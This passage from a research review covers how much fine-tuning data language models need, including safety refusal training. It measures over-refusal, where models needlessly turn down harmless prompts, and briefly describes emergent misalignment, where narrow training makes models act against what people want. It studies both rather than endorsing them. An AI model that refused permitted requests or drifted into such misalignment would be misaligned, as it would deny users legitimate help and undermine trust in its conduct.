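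Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, concluded nearly the opposite, that instruction tuning adds neither knowledge nor skills. They tuned Llama-2 and other base models on public datasets ranging from LIMA (1,000 examples) to Tülu 2 (326,000). They compared full tuning, which adjusts all of a model's parameters, with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small number of added ones. This restricts how much LoRA can change the model.

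With LoRA, the models produced nearly the same words as their base models at every dataset size, and most of the differences were in the first 5% of each sentence. GPT-4 Turbo graded answers to 800 open-ended prompts for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. No grade improved much when the dataset was 52 or 326 times as large. Full tuning changed the models' wording far more, but a model fully tuned on 326,000 examples got lower grades for factuality and helpfulness than one trained with LoRA on 1,000.

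Fully tuned models also repeated material from their training data in the wrong place. One answer about the largest and shortest words in English reused material from examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom. Human experts linked 87% of 1,000 false phrases from such models to a training example on a similar concept, compared with 13.9% of 500 phrases from LoRA models. Ghosh and colleagues call these links causal, but the experts found them by reading. Removing the suspected examples and retraining would be a stronger test of causation.

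These results support the conclusion that general chat datasets add little useful knowledge, but they don't show that tuning can't put new content into a model. Full tuning did so, though much of the content was wrong or misplaced. Ghosh and colleagues say that tuning for a particular domain or task might add skills, and that their findings may not apply to data such as worked mathematics. They did not use tests with answer keys, so their flat grades are compatible with Raghavendra and colleagues' falling error counts.

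The LoRA curve may also be flat partly because of LoRA itself. A method that barely alters the model could level off early even when the data contain plenty to learn. *Bits That Count* reports limits on how much information a given number of trained parameters can absorb and uses them to predict when LoRA will do worse than full fine-tuning.

### Replacing tuning with a prompt

A more direct way to find out what a base model can already do is to leave its parameters alone and change only the prompt. Lin and colleagues, who measured how little tuning changes a model's choice of tokens, also devised a prompt named URIAL, which puts some rules and three worked answers before the user's question. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, compared base models using URIAL with the tuned versions from the same developers.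 These are their scores on MT-Bench:

| Base model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, tuned | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

For two of these models, three examples in a prompt produced better first answers than the developer's tuning. The other two gained much more from tuning, especially on follow-ups. Some of the tuned models had also gone through preference training, so the gaps don't measure instruction tuning alone.

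A base model could do surprisingly well even without examples. Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored about 6.6 on first answers when it always picked the most probable token and a penalty discouraged repetition. URIAL raised this only to 7.0, while the tuned version scored 8.1. The base model was much more sensitive to these settings than the tuned one, so one effect of tuning is to make good answers depend less on how tokens are sampled.

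Llama-3.1-8B scored almost as well with three example answers without their questions (6.83) as with complete examples (6.95). With no examples, it scored 6.25. This is consistent with the idea that the examples mainly show the model what an answer looks like. But pairing each answer with the wrong question lowered the score to 5.69, so the content of the examples also affects the model's answers.

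Zhao and colleagues then used the same Instruct-SkillMix examples for prompting and for tuning. With more examples in the prompt, first-answer scores levelled off after 10 to 30. For Mistral-7B-v0.2, tuning did about as well as prompting up to 50 examples and then kept improving, up to 4,000. (Kaur and colleagues had found no MT-Bench gain beyond 1,000 when they tuned Mistral-7B on this data, so the last part of the rise may depend on the training settings.)

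Llama-3.1-8B needed 2,000 to 4,000 tuning examples to match the scores it got with 20 or 30 examples in the prompt. Prompting doesn't change a model's parameters, so the base model was already capable of those scores. Someone who saw only the tuning curve's slow rise over thousands of examples might well conclude that the model was learning something new.

Prompting is also a limited test of what a base model can do, because a model that scores badly with one prompt may do well with another. Adding more single-turn examples to the prompt made answers to follow-up questions worse, while tuning on the same examples made them better. But when Zhao and colleagues extended URIAL's three examples to two turns, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44.

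### Task complexity

Part of the dispute comes from vague words, since nobody had fixed what counts as "sufficient" tuning or "superficial" learning. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose to measure the length of a computer program instead. The complexity of a task is the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on it:

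C(T, δ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T ≥ δ }

C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T, with access to θ, ≥ δ }

Here T is the task, δ the target score, P a program and θ a model's parameters. A program that solves school mathematics problems from scratch would presumably be very long, because it would have to understand English as well as calculate. If the program can call a good language model, and the model's size doesn't count toward the program's length, it may need little more than a prompt. The hypothesis is then that many useful tasks are complex without a pretrained model but need only a short program with one.

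No procedure can compute the exact minimum length, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues build programs and use the lengths of the shortest ones they find as upper bounds. Some of the programs contain a prompt, some contain training examples and the code to train on them, and others contain trained LoRA parameters. Text takes fewer bits to store when the model predicts it well. A token with a probability of 1/8 takes three bits, and one with a probability of 1/2 takes one. The length doesn't include standard software libraries or the work of finding the program.

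The tested pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K without any adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes), much of which is the script itself, brought the largest model, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%. Reaching 78.4% took about 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes), and much longer programs brought no substantial improvement.

They also compared two smaller models, SmolLM3 3B and Olmo3 7B, at three stages: with random parameters, after pretraining and after post-training. With random parameters, no program they tried got Olmo3 7B above 1.1% on GSM8K. After pretraining, the best reached 67.6%. On IFEval, the best score rose from 26.6% to 68.5%. The 26.6% without pretraining suggests that some IFEval instructions, such as a ban on commas, are easy to obey by accident.

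High scores were therefore possible after pretraining, but not with the shortest programs. Olmo3 7B's best scores required programs of about 5 million bits (0.6 megabytes) on GSM8K and 25 million bits (3.1 megabytes) on IFEval. After post-training, lengthening programs beyond about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) made almost no difference to scores. Post-training also raised the best scores. SmolLM3's rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval.

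The figure for SmolLM3 on GSM8K probably exaggerates how much the pretrained model lacked. The score levelled off only with a program of 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes). The model's roughly 3 billion parameters take up 48 billion bits at 16 bits each, so this program seems to contain a complete retuned copy of the model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put their whole mathematics training set at about 30 million bits. A program that stored this set and repeated the training should produce the same model and be less than a thousandth as long.

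Another explanation for the drop after post-training is that both models' post-training included the training data for GSM8K and IFEval, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge, so the models had already been trained on these tasks. Post-training here also covers more than instruction tuning, so we can't credit the whole effect to supervised examples.

Still, the definition explains why both camps could have good evidence. Olmo3 32B went from below 30% to 72.2% with 4,358 bits, and the next six points took about 275 times as many. Zhou and colleagues were impressed by how little it takes to get a good model, while Raghavendra and colleagues measured how much more it takes to get a better one. Both results can lie on the same curve of score against program length, which is why the definition includes a target score. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to say how short a program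 must be, or how high its score, for learning to count as superficial, so people who agree about the whole curve could still disagree about the hypothesis.

### Bringing out an ability or teaching it

Donoway and colleagues try to separate the two cases by measuring how much useful information a model absorbs in training. They call the quantity excess description length (EDL):

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n · L

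In this formula, ℓᵢ is the model's loss on example i just before it first trains on that example, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples. Suppose the losses on four examples are 6, 4, 3 and 3 bits, and the finished model has an average loss of 2 bits. The EDL is then (6 + 4 + 3 + 3) − (4 × 2) = 8 bits. If the labels are random, the model can't learn anything that helps with new examples, and the EDL is about zero.

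When training brings out an ability that the model already has, the EDL per example should fall steadily as the dataset grows, because later examples add little. If training teaches a new ability instead, the EDL per example may rise at first, as the model combines pieces that are of little use separately. Learning the format complicates this comparison, because it happens early and also makes the loss drop quickly. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend measuring only the answer tokens.

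They also describe an experiment in which teaching models a skill such as multiplication in advance reduced the information needed for a later task by a factor of 10 to 100. This is better evidence than a comparison between different skills, because the task stays the same and only the preparation changes. *Bits That Count* reports that when an ability is already present, a model can often reach a large part of its best performance with a few bits from a single example.

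Fine-tuning can also achieve most of its gains by training very few parameters. According to *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance gap between an untuned model and a fully tuned one. Recovering 95% takes thousands or tens of thousands, which is still very few for a model with billions.

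Rapid learning is therefore evidence that the model already had the ability, and this evidence is stronger if the same model learns comparable but unfamiliar tasks slowly. The model's score before tuning is much weaker evidence because, as Donoway and colleagues point out, a hidden ability and a missing one can produce the same score.

An ability can also become harder to use after training. *Represented but misread* (2026) finds that post-training leaves a model's internal representation of a text largely intact but changes how the model reads it out. In Gemma 3 and OLMo 3 Think, less of the relevant information was available at the point where the model answers. The hypothesis may therefore hold for what a model represents but not for what the whole model can do.

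### Behaviour and capability

The distinction between a behaviour and a capability has to rest on something other than the number of examples needed to learn it. If we called everything that levels off early a behaviour and everything that keeps improving a capability, "behaviours need few examples" would be true by definition, and no experiment could test it.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) suggests one way to distinguish capabilities from behaviours. Having more of a capability, such as skill at arithmetic, is never worse. A propensity, which is close to what this report calls a behaviour, has an ideal range. For example, an answer can be too long or too short, and an assistant can be too cautious or not cautious enough. On this view, the distinction doesn't depend on how many examples a model needs, so answer length is a behaviour even if a model needs 10,000 examples to get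 it right, and recalling a fact is a capability even if the model learns it from one.

Once the kinds are defined separately, their link to the number of examples is an empirical tendency with exceptions. Learning the sub-question format took about 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving for thousands. But a hundred examples also taught Llama-3-8B new facts, and Llama-3.1-8B needed thousands of tuning examples to reach a chat score that a short prompt could already produce.

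The number also depends on factors unrelated to the kind of skill, including the base model, the quality of the answers, the training method, the sensitivity of the test and the target score. A behaviour with many special cases, such as following a company's rules for answering different complaints, could easily need more examples than a simple calculation.

### Instruction following and long reasoning

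Following instructions takes both habit and ability. Most models can write fewer than 100 words, so a model that exceeds such a limit probably has the wrong habit. Using a given word exactly five times across four paragraphs also takes counting and planning. IFEval combines results on both sorts of instruction, so a higher score could come from improvement in either. Scores for each type of instruction, with and without worked examples in the prompt, would help to distinguish changes in habit from changes in ability.

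For Olmo3 7B, the best score on IFEval took five times as many bits as the best score in mathematics. Both counts are upper bounds, so the true ratio may differ. IFEval is more likely to have needed more bits because instructions come in many forms, which the training data have to cover, than because it tests a deeper skill. Raghavendra and colleagues also found that scores rose less predictably for instruction following than for mathematics, coding or multihop questions.

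Long reasoning is harder to classify. Writing a long solution, checking it and starting again after a mistake are tendencies, and more of them is not always better, but they can raise the share of problems the model gets right. In the Interconnects post *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Nathan Lambert, the lead author of the Tülu 3 paper, rejects the superficial alignment hypothesis because post-training changes much more than style. He still sees post-training mainly as a way to bring out what a model can do, and treats long chains of thought as a behaviour.

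Whether a model "could already" solve a problem depends on what counts as an attempt. Suppose a model finds the answer only if it writes 10,000 tokens, but before tuning it always stops after 500. Tuning makes it write more, which raises its accuracy. The strong results of s1 and LIMO with about a thousand examples fit this description, though their starting models had already received a lot of other training.

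*Continually self-improving AI* goes further and argues that post-training can't elicit a capability that a model never acquired in pretraining, so pretraining limits what the tuned model can do. The premise is true almost by the definition of "elicit", but the conclusion doesn't follow, because tuning can also teach, as it did with the 100 news events. *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025) concludes that the size of the tuning set still matters for reasoning models, despite the results with about a thousand examples. If a model has already learned to work for longer and still improves with more data, the extra examples must have some other effect. They may make each step more reliable or teach the model new methods, but we can't tell which from the accuracy curve alone.

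## Do safety behaviours also seem to be learned from a few examples?

Only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 training examples dealt with safety. Each had a toxic or malicious prompt, and Zhou and colleagues wrote an answer that declined all or part of the request and explained why. LIMA answered 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts safely, but only 6 of the 10 that had malicious intent. It was more likely to answer unsafely when the malicious intent was only implied.

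With ten prompts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 80%. LIMA also had no version without the 13 examples, so we can't tell how much they contributed. Refusing is a behaviour rather than a capability, and if behaviours need few examples, a somewhat larger set should be enough.

### Refusing harmful requests

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) varied the amount of safety data, adding between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 Alpaca examples. Most of the safety examples were refusals by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Without safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness scores began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce the scores substantially. LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B behaved similarly.

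Two studies from 2026 also found early plateaus. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tuned four base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples. After training on bare refusals, none of the models complied with more than 5% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a common test, which left little room for improvement from larger sets of such refusals. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, trained an 8B Llama model on 600 to 1,800 safety examples and tested it on 2,000 other prompts from the same source. Unsafe answers fell from 2.75% with 600 examples to 1.00% with 1,000 and 0.70% with 1,800. The last drop, from 20 unsafe answers to 14, could easily be chance.

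Reasoning models can also learn safer behaviour from few examples. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) selected 1,000 examples from about 41,000, each with a reasoning trace that refers to a written safety policy. They trained five models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on these examples and tested them on 1,033 prompts from four safety tests. Depending on the model, the average share of safe answers was 35.8% to 68.4% before training and 90.3% to 96.1% after.

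STAR-1 has only one size, but Wang and colleagues also tested SafeChain, an older safety set, at two sizes. Going from 1,000 random examples to all 40,000 raised the average from 66.1% to 71.3% for the 1.5B model and from 67.1% to 70.6% for the 7B model. With 1,000 STAR-1 examples, the same models reached 90.3% and 93.3%, so the content of the examples mattered far more than a fortyfold increase in their number.

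*R1-ACT* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why so few examples can be enough. Given 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests, reasoning models could tell the two kinds apart about as well as ordinary assistants could, yet they usually complied with the harmful ones. Telling a 7B model to judge each request before answering lowered its compliance from 80.2% to 54.6% without any training. The model evidently had some relevant knowledge that it wasn't using, although 54.6% is still very high.

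Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) report the most extreme result in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They trained a 7B reasoning model on ten examples from each of three safety sets, and separately on about a thousand. The sets are STAR-1, R1-ACT and DirectRefusal, which teaches short, fixed refusals. The last column gives results on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

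| Training set | Examples | Safe answers, average of three tests | Score for not refusing harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 38.3% | 100.0% |
| DirectRefusal | 10 | 89.3% | 51.8% |
| | 1,000 | 99.5% | 49.8% |
| STAR-1 | 10 | 98.2% | 30.2% |
| | 1,000 | 98.4% | 49.2% |
| R1-ACT | 10 | 88.4% | 43.8% |
| | 959 | 98.4% | 81.2% |

The high scores in the third column with only ten examples may overstate how safe these models are, because a model that refused every request would score 100% there. The last column suggests that these models had moved some way towards refusing everything.

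### Harmless prompts that look harmful

Safety training can teach a model to react to words such as "kill" rather than to what the user wants. Bianchi and colleagues checked for this with 50 prompts from an early version of XSTest, including "How can I kill weeds?". After training on 2,000 safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave needlessly cautious answers to more than half of the prompts. Its win rate on 300 AlpacaEval prompts was 33.0%, compared with 30.2% without safety data. That difference is well within the margin of error, so a developer who looked only at this chat metric would have missed the problem.

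More data can reduce over-refusal. In the R1-ACT rows of the table, the score for not refusing harmless prompts nearly doubles when the training set grows from 10 examples to 959. All ten examples had harmful prompts, but about a tenth of the full set has harmless ones, so only the full set shows the model when to comply.

The wording of the refusals matters too. Kim and Kim made three versions of the same safety data. One had bare refusals, such as "I can't help with that", another had refusals followed by reasons, and the third had only the reasons. These are the shares of XSTest's harmless prompts that Llama-3.1-8B answered after training on each version:

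| Safety examples | Bare refusals | Refusals with reasons | Reasons only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48% | 39% | 71% |
| 512 | 32% | 37% | 75% |
| 1,024 | 24% | 36% | 71% |
| 2,048 | 16% | 35% | 70% |

With bare refusals, every doubling of the safety data made the model less useful, while AdvBench compliance stayed between 0% and 3%. With reasons only, its usefulness hardly changed. The other three models still lost 7 to 11 points with reasons only, so explanations reduce the problem but don't remove it. Perhaps a reason that names the harm gives the model something to learn besides the alarming words in the prompt.

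Li and colleagues found no rise in needless refusals as their safety set grew from 600 to 1,800 examples; the rate stayed between 11.4% and 13.0% on 500 harmless prompts. Their series begins at 600 examples, so the rate may have risen below that size. The measured rate also depends heavily on the test. After training at a higher learning rate on 2,400 random examples from the same source, the model refused 19% of harmless prompts on one test, 56% on XSTest and 73% on a third.

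They also varied the contents of the training set while keeping it at 2,400 examples. With only safety examples, the model gave unsafe answers to 2.1% of harmful prompts and refused 56.5% of harmless ones, averaged over several tests of each kind. When half of the examples were harmless prompts that look harmful, it gave unsafe answers to 4.4% of harmful prompts and refused 27.7% of harmless ones. With only such harmless prompts, the figures were 27.4% and 18.1%. Wang and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they added 915 harmless examples to STAR-1. The score for not refusing harmless prompts rose from 68.9% to 78.1%, but the share of safe answers to harmful prompts fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

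In both cases, the extra harmless examples made the model more willing to answer in general. Neither result shows a model that has fully learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A developer still has to decide how many needless refusals are acceptable for each harmful answer avoided.

### Plateaus on easy tests

Low compliance on AdvBench may only mean that the test is easy. Kim and Kim also ran four harder tests on models trained with 256 safety examples. The Llama model trained on bare refusals complied with 3% of AdvBench prompts but 31% of HarmBench prompts, and averaged 25% over the four harder tests. They didn't repeat these tests with larger safety sets, so we don't know whether more data would have lowered these rates.

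Li and colleagues did compare training set sizes on harder tests. They trained the 8B Llama model once on 2,400 random examples from WildJailbreak, a safety dataset that includes harmless prompts, and once on all 262,000.

| Test | What it measures | 2,400 examples | 262,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmEval | Unsafe answers | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| SALAD-Bench, plain requests | Unsafe answers | 5.9% | 5.7% |
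| SALAD-Bench, disguised requests | Unsafe answers | 33.1% | 14.9% |
| XSTest | Needless refusals | 12.4% | 6.4% |
| OKTest | Needless refusals | 23.7% | 6.6% |

The full set made almost no difference on HarmEval or on SALAD-Bench's plain requests, but the unsafe rate more than halved on SALAD-Bench's disguised requests. On S-Eval, another benchmark, unsafe answers fell from 19.8% to 14.3% for plain requests and from 32.1% to 23.3% for disguised ones. Needless refusals also fell. Training on the full set took about 109 times as many updates, however, which may explain some of these gains.

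A second model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, gave a different result. Its average unsafe rate barely changed, from 10.2% with the small set to 10.1% with the full one, although needless refusals fell by about five points. So whether more safety data helps depends on the base model, even on the same tests.

A model can also do well on several safety tests and poorly on another. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, the model trained on the full R1-ACT set gave safe answers to 98.4% of prompts across three tests, but 40.0% of its answers on a fourth, BeaverTails, were harmful. A different classifier scored the BeaverTails answers, so part of the gap may come from the scoring.

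These results help explain why Feuer and colleagues found higher SOS-Bench safety scores with larger public datasets. Those datasets are general, and larger ones may contain more refusals by accident. For instance, Bianchi and colleagues point out that models trained on ShareGPT inherit some of ChatGPT's refusals.

### What breadth means for a behaviour

A broad test of capabilities covers many skills, such as arithmetic, coding and reading, while one of a behaviour covers many situations in which that behaviour should or should not appear. The situations can differ in subject, phrasing, language and length of conversation. For refusals, they have to include both harmful and harmless requests.

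Phrasing alone can change the result. Bianchi and colleagues wrote the same safety data in two forms, as questions ("How do I break into a house?") and as instructions to write a guide. Models trained on the questions complied with harmful instructions more often than those trained on the instructions. Asking a model for its opinion was even less informative, because a model with no safety training would reject a hateful claim when asked whether it agreed, then write an argument for it when told to.

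None of these size series varied the language or the length of the conversation. This may matter, since LIMA did poorly in long chats until Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues to its training set. A model that learned to refuse from single English prompts may therefore need other examples to refuse reliably in Polish or in the tenth exchange of a conversation.

Breadth in the training data can partly replace quantity. Li and colleagues chose their safety prompts using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into patterns called features, many of which correspond to recognisable subjects such as financial fraud or biological weapons. The method repeatedly picks the prompt that adds the most new safety-related features per word. The 1,200 prompts chosen this way covered 91.7% of the features that a language model had labelled as safety-related, compared with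 70.8% for a random sample of the same size. The Llama model gave fewer unsafe answers after training on the final set of 2,400 examples, half of them harmless, than after training on all of WildJailbreak (4.4% against 10.8%), with about the same rate of needless refusals.

Detecting rare failures takes a test that is large as well as varied. If a model behaves badly in 1% of situations, a random sample of 100 situations has a 37% chance of including none of the bad ones (0.99¹⁰⁰), and a sample of about 300 reduces that chance to 5%. Three hundred rewordings of one request would not be as informative, because the model will probably respond to most of them in a similar way.

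### Training on one task can change behaviour elsewhere

The narrowest tests cover only the task in the training data, so they can miss large changes in the rest of the model's behaviour. Safety training can cause such changes. Xie and colleagues found that training on 1,000 DirectRefusal examples lowered their model's average on four reasoning tests from 57.8% to 18.5%. Reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4% as the safety set grew from 100 to 600 examples.

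Two studies disagree about the size of this effect. Wang and colleagues report that training on STAR-1 lowered their models' reasoning ability by only about one point on average, while Xie and colleagues measured a loss of 17 points with the same data. Xie and colleagues used a different starting model and a learning rate five times as high, which may explain much of the difference.

Emergent misalignment, which researchers began studying in 2025, is a more troubling case. Training a model on a narrow task makes it act against what people want from it on questions that have little to do with that task. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the change as broad but uneven, so a test with a few questions could easily miss it.

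They tried different learning schedules for one narrow task, but found no strong run that learned the task equally well while staying better aligned elsewhere. From a model's internal activity on each test question before the narrow training, they could partly predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. The training also shifted this activity in similar directions on the training prompts and the test questions. This suggests a general change in the model rather than a rule confined to the task, though the overlap does not prove that the shift caused the bad answers.

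Ordinary training data may have side effects too. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, a 2026 paper, describes a test of whether training on 2,000 school mathematics problems weakens a model's refusals. The test uses 420 harmful and 350 harmless prompts and repeats the training with five random seeds. A language model identifies the refusals, because searching for stock phrases misses some after fine-tuning. For example, the models that Kim and Kim trained on reasons alone can turn down a request without writing "I can't".
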